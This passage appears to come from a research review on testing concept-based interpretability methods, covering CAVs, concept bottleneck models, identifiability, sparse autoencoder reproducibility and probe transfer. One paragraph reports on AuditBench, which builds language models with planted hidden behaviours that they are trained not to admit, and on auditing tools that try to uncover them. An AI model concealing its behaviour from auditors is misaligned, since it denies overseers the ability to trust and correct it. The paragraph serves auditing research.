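This measure is 1 if all layers agree and 0.5 if a quarter of them disagree with the rest. It averaged 0.84 on Elements and 0.87 on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, but it was 0.5 or lower for 23% of the combinations of class and concept on Elements and 14% on the ResNet-50. A researcher who tests one layer will usually get the answer that most layers give, but the exceptions are too common to ignore.

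A CAV can also represent more than the concept it is named after, which Nicolson and colleagues call entanglement. They trained networks on three versions of Elements. When all combinations were equally likely, the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" were unrelated. When only triangles could be red, the two CAVs became slightly similar. When red and triangle always occurred together, the two CAVs were almost as similar as repeated CAVs for the same concept.

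In the version where only triangles could be red, "red" got a high TCAV score for "striped triangles". Nicolson and colleagues call the score misleading because the network correctly classified all 2,374 test pictures that contained a striped triangle, so they think it probably wasn't using colour. But everything red in this version is a triangle, so a network could treat red as an extra sign of a triangle and still make no mistakes. Recolouring green triangles and measuring the change in the class score, as Goyal and colleagues did with their bars, would show whether the network uses colour.

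Other tests are also limited because a network may not rely on the known patterns in its data. *CENDRe* (2026) tests methods on synthetic signals with known patterns and explicitly assumes that a network trained on them relies on those patterns. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) takes the safer approach of measuring each planted feature's causal effect and comparing the method's importance scores with it.

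Concepts that exclude each other also affect one another's CAVs. The CAV for "red" pointed away from those for "blue" and "green", so it partly represented "neither blue nor green". The effect was weaker in a version with six colours, as geometry would suggest. Three directions can all have a cosine of −0.5 with each other, but six can reach only −0.2. Nicolson and colleagues doubt that natural concepts, which rarely divide so neatly, will show such clear groups.

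A CAV can depend on where a concept appears, because a convolutional layer keeps separate numbers for each area of a picture. The CAV can be split into one piece per area, and the length of each piece, its spatial norm, shows how much that area contributes. When all the positive examples had their stripes on the left, the CAV was concentrated there too, so it represented "stripes on the left" even if the researcher labelled it "stripes". Such a CAV can also be useful. For the class "striped triangles on the left", CAVs for stripes on the left got high TCAV scores, while those for stripes on the right often did no better than random vectors, which is good evidence that the network treated the same concept differently in different places.

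### The effect of the negative examples

Nicolson and colleagues then studied a network that detects melanoma in photographs of skin. They trained CAVs with 70 positive examples each, for medical features such as regular and irregular vascular structures and for possible distractions such as a ruler. The probes for medical features were only 50% to 65% accurate when the negatives were random photographs. Accuracy rose to between 60% and 75% when the negatives were photographs that experts had labelled as lacking the feature.

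The better probes had a different problem. "Regular vascular structures" and "irregular vascular structures" should be opposites, but their CAVs had a cosine similarity of 0.11, while the CAV for "regular vascular structures" had a similarity of zero or below with every other concept. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that the shared negatives caused this. If none of the negatives shows vascular structures, both probes can succeed by detecting vascular structures of any kind, without distinguishing regular from irregular. The similarity disappeared with random negatives, but those probes were barely better than guessing.

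They concluded that neither set of CAVs could support an explanation, even though many of the TCAV scores had looked convincing. These scores agreed across layers and linked irregular features to malignant moles, as dermatologists do. A researcher who hadn't compared the supposed opposites could easily have reported that the network reasons like an expert.

Nicolson and colleagues recommend three checks:

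- Train CAVs in several layers. The TCAV score for "ruler" was above the random average in one layer and below it in another, with almost equally accurate probes, so they drew no conclusion about rulers.
- Compare the CAVs of related concepts to see whether the similarities make sense, and remember that a high TCAV score may be due to an associated concept.
- Plot the spatial norms. The CAV for dark borders was concentrated at the top of the picture, and randomly flipping the training examples made the probe more accurate.

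These checks don't require concept labels for the task's own pictures, but they do require some idea of how the concepts should be related and where they should appear. A CAV can pass all of them and still be wrong.

### Functions with known descriptions

Elements tests directions that researchers have already named. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a language model can find the right description itself. Its more than 2,000 functions were written to stand in for parts of a network. Some do arithmetic or edit strings, some give the capital of a country unless the country is in a certain region, and some rate how closely a word is associated with a concept such as road transport. The language model can run a function on any inputs it chooses and must then describe the function.

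Schwettmann and colleagues know the rule behind each function, so they can score each description. For numeric functions, the language model also writes code, whose squared error must be below 10% of the function's average squared value. For string functions, the code must reproduce the outputs on test inputs exactly. To score descriptions in words, a second language model chooses which of three examples fits the description, so random guessing would be right a third of the time.

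GPT-4, the best of the four models tested, succeeded on 33% of numeric functions and 23% of string functions when judged by its code. Its descriptions of the string functions in words scored 82% on a multiple-choice test, so that test is far more lenient. On functions that stand for concepts, GPT-4 scored 56% when it had to think of all the words to try, and 89% when it was given ten words, two of which fitted the concept. Without those ten words, it tended to start with words like "apple" and "dog", which reveal little about a function that responds to *The New York Times*. Today's models would almost certainly do better, but the result is still a reason to be wary of descriptions based on a narrow set of inputs.

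The planted ground truth is approximate here too, because another language model, Vicuna-13B, computes the concept functions by rating words as instructed. Its average rating was 0.85 for words that people had linked to the concept and 0.08 for words linked to other concepts.

### Transformers with a known algorithm

Researchers can also build known algorithms into a network. Tracr compiles a program into the weights of a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, so researchers know what every part computes. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) argue in *InterpBench* that compiled networks are too artificial because most of their weights and activations are zero, so they instead trained 86 small transformers to follow known algorithms.

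The training swaps activations between inputs. Suppose one component should hold the sum of the first two numbers in a list, and the network should output the sum of all three. If the network is processing 1, 2, 4 and the component is given its activation from the list 5, 5, 1, the output should become 10 + 4 = 14. Training penalises any other answer. Gupta and colleagues also swap the activations of components that should play no part, and penalise any change in the output. Without this second penalty, networks could pass the first test while unrelated components still influenced their answers.

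They then scored five methods by how well each identified the connections the algorithm uses. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, clearly beat subnetwork probing, although earlier comparisons on circuits worked out by hand had found little difference between the two. Edge attribution patching, which estimates the effect of an intervention from gradients, did poorly in its basic form.

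### Annotated and altered birds

Annotated photographs are a weaker test, because the annotations record what is in each picture but not what the network uses. *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence: Metrics and Benchmarks* (Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett, 2025) applied three measures to a post-hoc concept bottleneck model on the bird photographs described earlier. The annotations for these photographs also give the positions of 12 body parts.

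Their global measure compares the model's weights for a concept across all 200 species with the annotations. Many concepts scored near zero or below, and "black eye" scored −0.63, where 1 would be perfect agreement. These scores are weaker evidence of a mismatch than they appear, because a feature that most birds share does little to separate species and need not get large weights.

Another measure is how often the concept that contributed most to a prediction is present in the photograph. It was present only 49% of the time, or 55% when the prediction was correct. For an American redstart, which has a black throat, the top concept was "white throat". Part of the explanation may be that a contribution is a weight multiplied by a concept score, and two negative numbers give a positive product. The lack of a white throat may therefore have counted as evidence for the prediction. When Aysel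 and colleagues ranked concepts by score alone, the top one was present 84% of the time. Whatever the cause, a user who reads "white throat" as the reason for the prediction will be misled.

The location results are harder to excuse because they were only slightly better than chance. The twelfth of the picture where the top concept was most active contained the centre of the correct body part 13% of the time, compared with about 8% for a random twelfth. The half where it was most active contained the centre 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

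*Measuring What Matters* reviews the ten datasets that researchers use most for concept bottleneck models. It finds noisy, missing or subjective concept labels in every one, and all three problems in the bird data.

*SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) avoids some of this by deliberately changing one attribute in each picture. Bader and colleagues generated 38,400 realistic pictures of 33 bird species, each with one attribute replaced, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. Concept bottleneck models could not reliably detect the new attribute. One gave the altered blue jay exactly the same concepts as a normal one, including a blue crown. This supports the suspicion that such models recognise the species and then list its usual attributes. The changes should have been easy to see, because Bader and colleagues kept only the pictures in which another model recognised the new attribute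 most confidently, and people checked samples of them.

### From planted concepts to natural ones

If a method succeeds on planted concepts, we can conclude that it will work on an ordinary network only if we assume that the ordinary network adds no difficulty the method can't handle. We need a weaker assumption to conclude from a failure that the method will also fail on an ordinary network, which is that the ordinary network is at least as difficult.

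Critics object to inferring that a method will work on learned concepts because it works on planted ones, which are cleaner and more independent. In Elements, a shape is either striped or not, and the experimenter decides which properties go together. Brill and Ingebretsen Carlson (2026), in *Critical Percolation as a Synthetic Data Model for Interpretability*, add that synthetic data typically lack the hierarchy of natural data, in which broad categories contain narrower ones. They propose data with a built-in tree of hidden variables and find that linear probes can read these variables from a trained network. This addresses one difference between planted and learned concepts, but nobody has a complete list. The objection seems right, so success on planted concepts is a reason to try a method on learned ones but not to rely on it there.

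Gupta and colleagues accept that their networks are much simpler than real language models, since each contains only one algorithm, but argue that a method that can't find the right circuit in a simple network won't find it in a large one. This is persuasive as long as the planted case is easier, but planting can create new difficulties. The gradients in their networks were unusually small, possibly because they had trained the networks to perfection, and this may be why some gradient-based methods did badly. Those methods might do better on an ordinary network. Similarly, few natural concepts overlap as completely as red and triangle did in one version of Elements.

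Even a genuine failure refutes only a general claim. For example, one misleading TCAV score is enough to show that a high score doesn't always mean the network uses the concept, but it doesn't show how often natural networks produce such scores. So it matters that Nicolson and colleagues also measured the disagreement between layers on ImageNet.

*Measuring What Matters* proposes a more careful rule, that a finding should carry over when the real task shares the mechanism behind it. Its main benchmark uses pictures of robots, and a known rule determines each robot's type from its body parts. In one experiment, CLIP labelled the concepts for a bottleneck model. Replacing all the model's concept scores with the correct answers lowered accuracy from 72% to 54%, although it should have helped.

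To find out why, the researchers rounded the model's scores to yes or no. Accuracy fell by a similar amount, although no answer had changed. The classifier must therefore have relied on extra information in the exact scores, a problem known as leakage. After identifying this cause with the planted data, the researchers found the same drop on two real datasets, which makes a much better case than the robots alone.

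In language models, researchers plant behaviours more often than concepts. *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as a political loyalty, that they were trained not to admit. The training method greatly affected how often an AI investigator uncovered the behaviour. Models trained on synthetic documents were easier to expose than those trained on demonstrations.

Some of these models may not show the behaviour planted in them. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of them, and only seven passed. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than a control model. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether tools that help with planted behaviours also help with those that arise naturally.

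## The view that the data do not determine the mapping

Tests on planted concepts work because the researcher already knows the right answer. On the most sceptical view, the data from an ordinary network may not determine the right answer. Quite different mappings between activations and concepts can fit every activation and output equally well, and then no test on those data can show which is right. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because the mappings would fit those too.

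Statisticians call this the problem of identifiability. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) applies the idea to concepts. In this framework, an explanation of a layer specifies how often each combination of concept values occurs and how those values produce activations. An explanation is identifiable if every other permitted explanation that predicts the same distribution of activations differs from it only in harmless ways, such as the order of the concepts. Identifiability therefore depends on which explanations a researcher permits. Concepts that are identifiable among linear explanations may not be identifiable if the researcher also permits nonlinear ones.

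### Rotated concepts

The standard example uses concepts that come in degrees. Suppose the strength of stripes, c₁, and the strength of hooves, c₂, are independent and normally distributed (Gaussian), each with mean 0 and variance 1. A layer mixes them linearly, h = Gc, and to keep the numbers simple let h₁ = c₁ and h₂ = c₂. Someone who sees only the activations could propose two other concepts:

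c₁′ = 0.8h₁ + 0.6h₂
c₂′ = −0.6h₁ + 0.8h₂

These are the original concepts rotated by 37°. Each has a variance of 0.64 + 0.36 = 1, and their covariance is −0.48 + 0.48 = 0, which for variables like these means that they are independent. The new concepts therefore have exactly the same distribution as the old ones. They also determine the activation, since h₁ = 0.8c₁′ − 0.6c₂′ and h₂ = 0.6c₁′ + 0.8c₂′. Any other angle works just as well, because for every rotation R

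h = Gc = (GRᵀ)(Rc)

Experiments on the network don't show which pair of concepts is correct. Both pairs reproduce every output, so both have a completeness score of 1. Raising c₁′ by one moves the activation by (0.8, 0.6), and the effect on the output is easy to calculate with either pair. The pairs differ only in which pictures they count as showing stripes. If a picture counts as striped when the strength is above zero, about 20% of pictures (37/180) are classified differently. After a rotation by 90°, the concept called "stripes" measures hooves, and the share classified differently rises to 50%.

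Labels can determine which mapping is correct. With two concepts, if the exact strength of both is known in one picture, only one rotation and one mirror image still fit, and a second picture normally settles which is right. With d concepts, there are d(d − 1)/2 angles to determine, and d pictures with known strengths for every concept are enough, unless the pictures are redundant. For 1,000 concepts, that means 1,000 pictures and a million known strengths.

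Yes-or-no labels only narrow the possibilities. With two concepts, the possible directions for "stripes" form a circle, and n labels on random pictures leave an arc 360/(n + 1) degrees wide on average. After 20 labels, the arc is about 17° wide, and the directions at its two ends still classify almost 10% of pictures differently. The number of labels needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of dimensions, so 20 labels narrow the direction far less in a real layer, which has many more dimensions.

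A few labels are much more useful once something else has ruled out the rotations. Suppose a method has found 1,000 correct directions, and we only need to learn which one is "stripes" and which way it points. That leaves 2,000 candidates. If the concepts are independent and each is present half the time, each label eliminates about half of the remaining wrong candidates, so the expected number left after 20 labels is 0.002. Twenty labels are therefore enough to identify a direction in a reliable list, but far too few to find one in a large layer without such a list.

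None of this undermines a test on held-out labels, because such a test doesn't depend on whether the activations alone identify the concept.

### The intersection theorem

Squires and Ravikumar also give an example in which the activation has only two values, high and low. Suppose it is high for half of all inputs. On an exact explanation, the concept is present in half of the inputs, and the activation is high exactly when the concept is present. On a noisy explanation, the concept is present in three quarters of the inputs, and the activation is high for two thirds of those and for no others. Since 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2, both explanations predict the same share of high activations.

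The two explanations differ on the inputs with low activation. The exact explanation implies that none of these inputs has the concept, while the noisy one implies that half of them do. Unlabelled inputs can't show which is right, but five labelled inputs with low activation probably could. If the noisy explanation is right, the chance that all five lack the concept is only 1 in 32.

The intersection theorem offers a systematic way to look for rival explanations. The researcher starts with an explanation that fits and considers every way of recoding its concepts, that is, replacing their values one-to-one with new values. Any rival explanation must come from a recoding that meets two conditions: the researcher's assumptions permit the distribution of the new concepts, and they permit a way of producing the activations from those concepts. If the only recodings that meet both conditions are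 harmless, the concepts are identifiable.

The theorem requires all permitted explanations to share the same noise process, which excludes the two-value example. They must also agree on which concept values are possible.

For the rotated concepts, linear mixing permits every invertible linear recoding. If the concepts must also be independent with a variance of 1, only rotations and reflections remain, because they don't change the joint distribution of the two strengths. Other distributions don't have this symmetry. Suppose stripes and hooves are each +1 when present and −1 when absent, with equal probability. Rotating them by 45° gives (c₁ + c₂)/√2 and (c₂ − c₁)/√2. Whenever one of these is nonzero, the other is zero, so they aren't independent and the assumptions rule them out. More generally, Comon proved in 1994 that if at most one concept is normally distributed, only changes of order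 and sign remain.

Independence is a strong assumption for real concepts, since some occur together, as stripes and hooves do in zebras. Sparse autoencoders rely on a different assumption, that only a few concepts are active at once. Squires and Ravikumar show that the concept directions are determined up to order and scale if at most s concepts are active at once, the mixing is linear, and no direction in any group of 2s is a linear combination of the others. Their result also assumes that every combination of up to s concepts can occur, including implausible ones.

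Ordinary sparse autoencoders don't enforce the condition on the directions, so Squires and Ravikumar suggest checking it after training. The exact check is too slow for large sets, but a faster one uses the largest cosine similarity between any two directions. In any autoencoder with 32,768 directions for a layer of 768 numbers, at least one pair must have a similarity of about 0.036 or more in absolute value, so the faster check can't confirm uniqueness for more than 14 active concepts. Even if an autoencoder passes, the guarantee covers only alternatives that meet the same conditions.

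### Right sums from wrong digits

Training on a task can leave concepts undetermined even when the rule that connects them to the answer is known. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with digit addition. A network reads two handwritten digits separately, and a fixed rule adds the readings. The training labels give only the sum.

Suppose a network has just two training examples: a 4 and a 5 with the sum 9, and a 3 and a 2 with the sum 5. If it reads 2 as 4, 3 as 1, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6, it still gets both sums right, because 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5. Marconato and colleagues call this a reasoning shortcut, in which the network reaches correct answers through wrong concepts. There are ten ways to split 9 between the 4 and the 5, and six ways to split 5 between the 3 and the 2, so 60 readings fit the data and only one of them is right.

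More data can solve this version of the problem. If the training set contains every pair of digits, it contains two 4s with the sum 8, so the network has to read 4 as 4. The same goes for every other digit.

Now suppose the network only has to predict whether the sum is odd or even. It can read every even digit as 0 and every odd digit as 1 and still classify every pair correctly. Any reading works if it either preserves the parity of every digit or reverses it for every digit. There are 2 × 5¹⁰ such readings, or almost 20 million, and no amount of training data would exclude any of them.

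Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, trained networks on both tasks without digit labels. They measured F1 separately for the answers and the digits, where 1 is perfect. On addition, a concept bottleneck model that also had to learn the rule scored 0.98 for the sums and 0.99 for the digits. On parity, it scored 0.90 for the answers and 0.09 for the digits. A model with the correct rule built in scored 0.99 for the parity answers and 0.43 for the digits.

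Wrong concepts can lead to wrong answers once the data change. In another experiment, Bortolotti and colleagues left all pairs in which an even digit comes before an odd one out of the training data. The bottleneck model scored 0.99 on the kinds of pairs it had seen and 0.01 on the missing kind. One shortcut that would fail this way is to read each digit's parity as 0 or 1 and subtract the second value from the first. Labelling all the digits during training raised the score on the missing pairs only to 0.40, because the network could still learn a wrong rule. Labelling the digits and also training on the correct rule raised the score to 0.97.

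Marconato and colleagues give an example with higher stakes. A car that must stop for pedestrians and for red lights can mistake every pedestrian for a red light and still stop each time. If engineers reuse its concepts in an ambulance that is allowed to cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will not stop for pedestrians either.

### When renaming the units helps

The units of a network trained without concept labels have no names, so researchers match them to concepts after training. Bortolotti and colleagues use the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest correlations. Matching recovers the concepts exactly if each unit depends on a single true concept and has a different output for each value of that concept.

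The shortcut with two training sums meets this condition. One labelled picture of each digit is enough to show that the outputs 4, 1, 3 and 6 stand for 2, 3, 4 and 5. Translating the outputs before adding them also corrects new sums. For a 2 and a 4, this changes 4 + 3 = 7 to 2 + 4 = 6.

Matching can't fix a network that outputs 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd digit. Whatever names we give the two outputs, the network can identify at most two of the ten digits correctly. A labelled picture of a 2 and one of a 4 are enough to reveal the problem, because both produce the same output. Matching also fails when each unit mixes several concepts, as after the rotation by 37°, where neither unit measures stripes alone.

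Bortolotti and colleagues tried to prevent such failures without concept labels. Contrastive learning, which rewards a network for treating altered copies of a picture alike and different pictures differently, reduced the merging of digits. It did not make the digit readings more accurate, and neither did requiring the network to rebuild its input from the concepts.

### Different seeds, different features

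Sparse autoencoders provide evidence that the ambiguity matters in practice. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders, each with 32,768 features, on the same layer of Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order. Only the random seed, which sets the starting weights, differed.

Paulo and Belrose matched the features with the Hungarian algorithm twice, once by the weights that detect a feature and once by the weights that write it back into the activation. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42% of features were shared. For an autoencoder with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, a larger language model, the figure was 30%. When they trained nine autoencoders on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in a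 typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

The unshared features were harder to describe on average, but many had good descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description had a detection score of 0.87. A good description therefore doesn't guarantee that a second training run would find the same feature.

The amount of disagreement depends on the method. Older ReLU autoencoders agreed more than newer TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of features active. Earlier studies of small ReLU autoencoders on GPT-2 found that they shared more than 90% of their features. Longer training increased the overlap, and adding features reduced it.

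Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to local optima, solutions that no small change can improve even though a better one may exist elsewhere. Non-identifiability, by contrast, would remain even if training always found the best solution. Overlap increases with longer training, which suggests that imperfect training is at least part of the cause. Two autoencoders might also find different parts of a longer list of real features, so that both are right but incomplete. A researcher with a single autoencoder can't tell these cases apart. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder's features are a useful way to divide up activations, not a complete list of what the network uses. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) likewise warns that functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features.

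### Mappings that are too flexible

Swapping activations between inputs, as the InterpBench researchers did, seems to show what a network computes. To apply the test to an ordinary network, researchers must first find where it stores each intermediate result of the algorithm they are testing for. They look for an alignment map φ, an invertible function that transforms an activation h so that one part of φ(h) holds the result. They swap that part between two inputs, convert back with φ⁻¹ and run the rest of the network. The score is the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer that the algorithm would give after the same swap.

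Researchers usually require φ to be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without this restriction, a perfect map exists between any network and any algorithm for the task the network solves. Such a map can work like a lookup table. If every input has its own activation, φ can map that activation to whatever intermediate result the algorithm would have for that input. After a swap, φ⁻¹ can return an activation that leads to the required answer.

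The theorem assumes that different inputs have different activations at every layer and that each layer has some activation for every possible answer. It also assumes that the inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can, and that the algorithm's steps fit the order of the layers. Sutter and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable for real networks.

In their experiments, flexible maps worked even where the theorem doesn't apply. One task used sentences in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, so the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm records the order of the names and uses it to choose the answer. With a flexible map, language models with random weights scored 100% for matching this algorithm, although they couldn't do the task.

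The proof shows only that a map exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that a learned map would work on new inputs. However, Sutter and colleagues computed their scores on held-out swaps, so memorising the training swaps can't fully explain the scores. In a small network that compared pairs of inputs, an algorithm that starts by copying the first input scored only about 50% with every kind of map. They suspect that their flexible map was not flexible enough.

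Linear maps gave more sensible results. On a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the linear map's score rose during training along with the model's ability to do the task, and came close to perfect only at the end. But growing evidence suggests that networks store some concepts nonlinearly. A linear map can miss those concepts, and a map flexible enough to find them may also find an algorithm that the network doesn't use. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose a level of flexibility in between.

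### Conditions that restore uniqueness

Defenders of concept discovery reply that the right assumptions make the mapping unique. For concept models trained on a task, Bortolotti and colleagues prove that a model that fits perfectly has the right concepts, up to order and renaming, under four conditions. The input must determine the concepts, and the concepts must determine the answer. The task must have no shortcuts in which the model always reads a given combination of concepts the same way. Finally, splitting probability between two readings must not make an answer more likely. Counting a task's shortcuts requires knowing the true concepts and the true rule, which are known for tasks with digits but not for most of what a language model does.

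*Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (Zheng, Xie and Zhang, 2025) uses differences between classes instead. Earlier theorems assumed, for example, that each pixel depends on only one concept or that the concepts' contributions add up. This paper allows almost any smooth way of producing inputs from concepts, as long as it loses no information.

Suppose the class "shark" involves the concepts "predator", "sleek body" and "ocean", and the class "turtle" involves "shell" and "ocean". Comparing the two classes separates "predator" and "sleek body" from the turtle's concepts, but not from each other. Separating those two requires another class, such as a sleek animal that is not a predator. With enough variety among the classes, every concept that depends on class can be recovered, up to order and a possibly nonlinear change of scale.

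The theorem requires class labels, which are usually much easier to get than concept labels, and enough variation to show which concepts go with which classes. The learned model must use no more links between classes and concepts than actually exist. The concepts must also vary independently within each class. Zheng and colleagues argue that "wings" and "feathers" are related in general but independent among birds. This independence can easily fail in photographs. A close-up of a zebra shows its stripes but not its hooves, so the two are related even among zebras.

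Some conclusions don't need a unique set of concepts. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, studied how a model infers a task from examples in its prompt. They proved that, in a linear version of the problem, data from enough different tasks determine the subspace containing the relevant concepts, but not the axes within it. They then looked for such a subspace in Llama 3 8B, whose activations have 4,096 dimensions. Corrupting the examples in a prompt made the model less accurate. Restoring the original activation in 68 to 73 dimensions recovered 78.8% of the lost accuracy, while restoring only the remaining dimensions recovered none. Rotating the axes within the subspace would not change this finding, but a claim that one axis stands for a particular relation would need further evidence.

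Researchers can test some of the conditions for uniqueness. If concepts recovered under an independence assumption turn out to be related, something in the explanation is wrong. But passing such a test can't establish the condition that rules out rival mappings. If two mappings fit the same data and a condition excludes one of them, the data are also compatible with the condition being false. Linear mixing is one such condition, and Squires and Ravikumar note that once the mixing may be nonlinear, independence no longer identifies the concepts in any useful sense. A linear explanation with perfectly independent concepts therefore has nonlinear rivals that fit just as well, and evidence for the linear explanation has to come from other sources, such as concept labels or knowledge of how the activations arose.

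## Whether a mapping learned on borrowed data or labels holds for the task at hand

Researchers can use concept labels to settle questions that activations alone leave open, but they seldom have labels for the inputs they care about. Some use a few labelled examples, often from another dataset, and others use substitute labels from another model. Critics of both approaches doubt that a mapping learned this way still works on the task's own inputs.

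### One network, two probe datasets

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, produced two sets of explanations for a ResNet18 that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. The probe dataset was ADE20k (19,733 pictures) for one set and Pascal (10,103 pictures) for the other. Both datasets belong to the Broden collection and have human labels for objects and their parts.

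The simplest explanation was a regression that predicts the network's answer from the human concept labels. With ADE20k, the top concepts for a hockey arena included "grandstand", "goal" and "ice rink", while with Pascal they were "plaything" and "road". "Dog" was among the top concepts for a corn field only with Pascal, where 12% of pictures show a dog, compared with 0.5% in ADE20k. Pascal's bedroom pictures also tend to be close-ups of a person or animal on a bed, while ADE20k's show whole rooms.

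Ramaswamy and colleagues then labelled neurons with a method called NetDissect. It measures how much the area of a picture where a neuron is active overlaps with the area where people have marked a concept, and divides that overlap by the total area the two cover. The concept with the highest score becomes the neuron's label. Of 123 neurons active enough to label with both ADE20k and Pascal, 60 got very different labels from the two datasets. One was labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

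Some neurons might respond to both concepts. A draft of the supplement to *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, which counts 69 mismatched neurons instead of 60, rejects this explanation because only 7 of the 69 scored above the usual threshold for both labels. But a neuron can respond to both concepts and still score below the threshold for one of them. If a dataset contains hardly any pool tables, they will make up only a tiny part of the neuron's whole active area, so "pool table" will score close to zero even for a neuron that responds to every pool table.

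The CAVs from the two datasets also differed. For 32 reasonably common concepts, the average AUC was 0.92 on ADE20k and 0.88 on Pascal, but the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08. For "rock" it was slightly negative. Two random vectors in this 512-dimensional layer typically have a similarity about 0.04 above or below zero. Ramaswamy and colleagues concluded that an explanation can be used only for images like those in its probe dataset.

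They also found that concepts tend to be harder to learn than the classes they explain. They trained a linear classifier for each concept on a ResNet18's activations and measured its average precision, which is high if the classifier ranks pictures with the concept above the rest. After adjusting for how common each concept or class is, they found a median of 7.6% for Broden's concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes. For birds, the median was 2.3% for the attributes and 65.9% for the species. All five top concepts for "bathroom", including "toilet" and "shower", were harder to learn than "bathroom" itself.

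Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that an explanation can be correct only if its concepts are easy to learn. This seems too strict. If five independent clues are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 84% of the time, so a network could recognise bathrooms more reliably than any object in them. Comparing how well concepts and classes are learned also favours the classes, because the network was trained to predict them, while each concept got only a linear classifier on existing activations. Still, a probe for "screen door" with an average precision of 9.6% is weak evidence about screen doors, whichever dataset it was trained on.

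People also make mistakes with concepts. In a study with 125 participants, Ramaswamy and colleagues showed pictures with a list of concepts and asked which ones were present. With 8 concepts, participants recognised 72% of those in the picture and took about 17 seconds. With 32, they recognised 57% and took 46 seconds. Whatever the length of the list, the concepts they ticked pointed to the network's answer, out of four classes, about 64% of the time. Participants who saw example pictures instead of concepts got 60%. Asked about list length, 82% preferred 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and 6% preferred 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore recommend a limit of 32, far below the hundreds that many methods use.

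Their main advice is to choose a probe dataset that resembles the network's training data. In the supplement, they measure this resemblance without concept labels by resetting the network's last layer and retraining it on the probe dataset to imitate the original network's predictions. The retrained network matched the original on 63.7% of pictures with Pascal and 75.7% with ADE20k. For a bird classifier, with probe pictures from the same collection as the training data, it matched on 89.3%. An explanation built from concept labels is unlikely to do better than the retrained network, which has the full activations. Pascal's lower figure may be partly due to its smaller size.

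### Why class accuracy is no help

Schmalwasser and colleagues studied the same problem in post-hoc concept bottleneck models, where a linear layer called the concept projection turns the activation h(x) into concept scores p(x). With c(x) as the true concepts, the projection's error is

J = average over the task's inputs of L(p(x), c(x))

where L is a loss that grows as the scores move away from the truth, and a faithful projection is one with the smallest possible J. That error may still be large. If a network's activations contain no information about beak length, even the best projection will be bad at detecting it, and that projection still counts as faithful. The definition thus covers only the errors that better data or labels could have prevented.

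Developers can't compute J without true labels, so they usually report the whole model's class accuracy. To test how informative that measure is, Schmalwasser and colleagues filled the concept projection with random numbers, froze it and trained only the classifier that follows it. As they added more random concepts, class accuracy approached that of a network without a bottleneck. Models with real concepts, taken from Broden or from lists written by a language model, were only marginally more accurate than models with random projections of the same size. The results were similar on images of birds, on Elements and on two collections of small everyday photographs.

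Meaningless scores can preserve everything in an activation, like "wheels" and "moustache" in the zebra example. There can even be fewer scores than numbers in the layer, because activations usually vary in far fewer ways. Suppose a layer has three numbers, but the third is always the sum of the other two. Take two arbitrary scores:

s₁ = h₁ + 2h₂ − h₃
s₂ = 3h₁ − h₂ + h₃

Since h₃ = h₁ + h₂, the two scores simplify to s₁ = h₂ and s₂ = 4h₁. A classifier can recover all three activations from these scores and then do whatever the original network did. More generally, if the activations lie in a flat m-dimensional part of the layer, m random scores are almost certain to preserve all the information in them. For curved shapes, the number of scores required grows roughly in proportion to m, but only with the logarithm of the layer's size.

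### The distance between two datasets

To find out whether a concept learned on borrowed data carries over, Schmalwasser and colleagues use a result that Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved for classifiers in general:

task error ≤ borrowed error + d/2 + λ

Here λ is the lowest combined error that any single probe achieves on the two datasets. The term d/2 is the largest difference, over all pairs of probes, between how often the two probes disagree on the borrowed data and how often they disagree on the task data.

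To prove the bound, let q be the probe whose errors on the two datasets have the smallest sum, λ. Wherever our probe is wrong on the task, either q is wrong too or the two probes disagree, so our probe's task error is at most q's task error plus their rate of disagreement on the task. That rate is at most d/2 higher than their rate of disagreement on the borrowed data, which is at most the sum of their errors there, because they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. Our probe's task error is therefore at most its error on the borrowed data plus d/2 plus λ.

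Estimating d takes no concept labels. One trains a classifier to tell from an activation which dataset the input came from. If its error rate is e, then

d ≈ 2(1 − 2e)

If the classifier can only guess, e is 50% and d is 0. If e is 30%, d is 0.8, and a probe with a 5% error on the borrowed data could have an error of up to 45% plus λ on the task. This bound is too loose to give much assurance. Ben-David and colleagues also note that the estimate is a lower bound on d, and a guarantee would need an upper bound.

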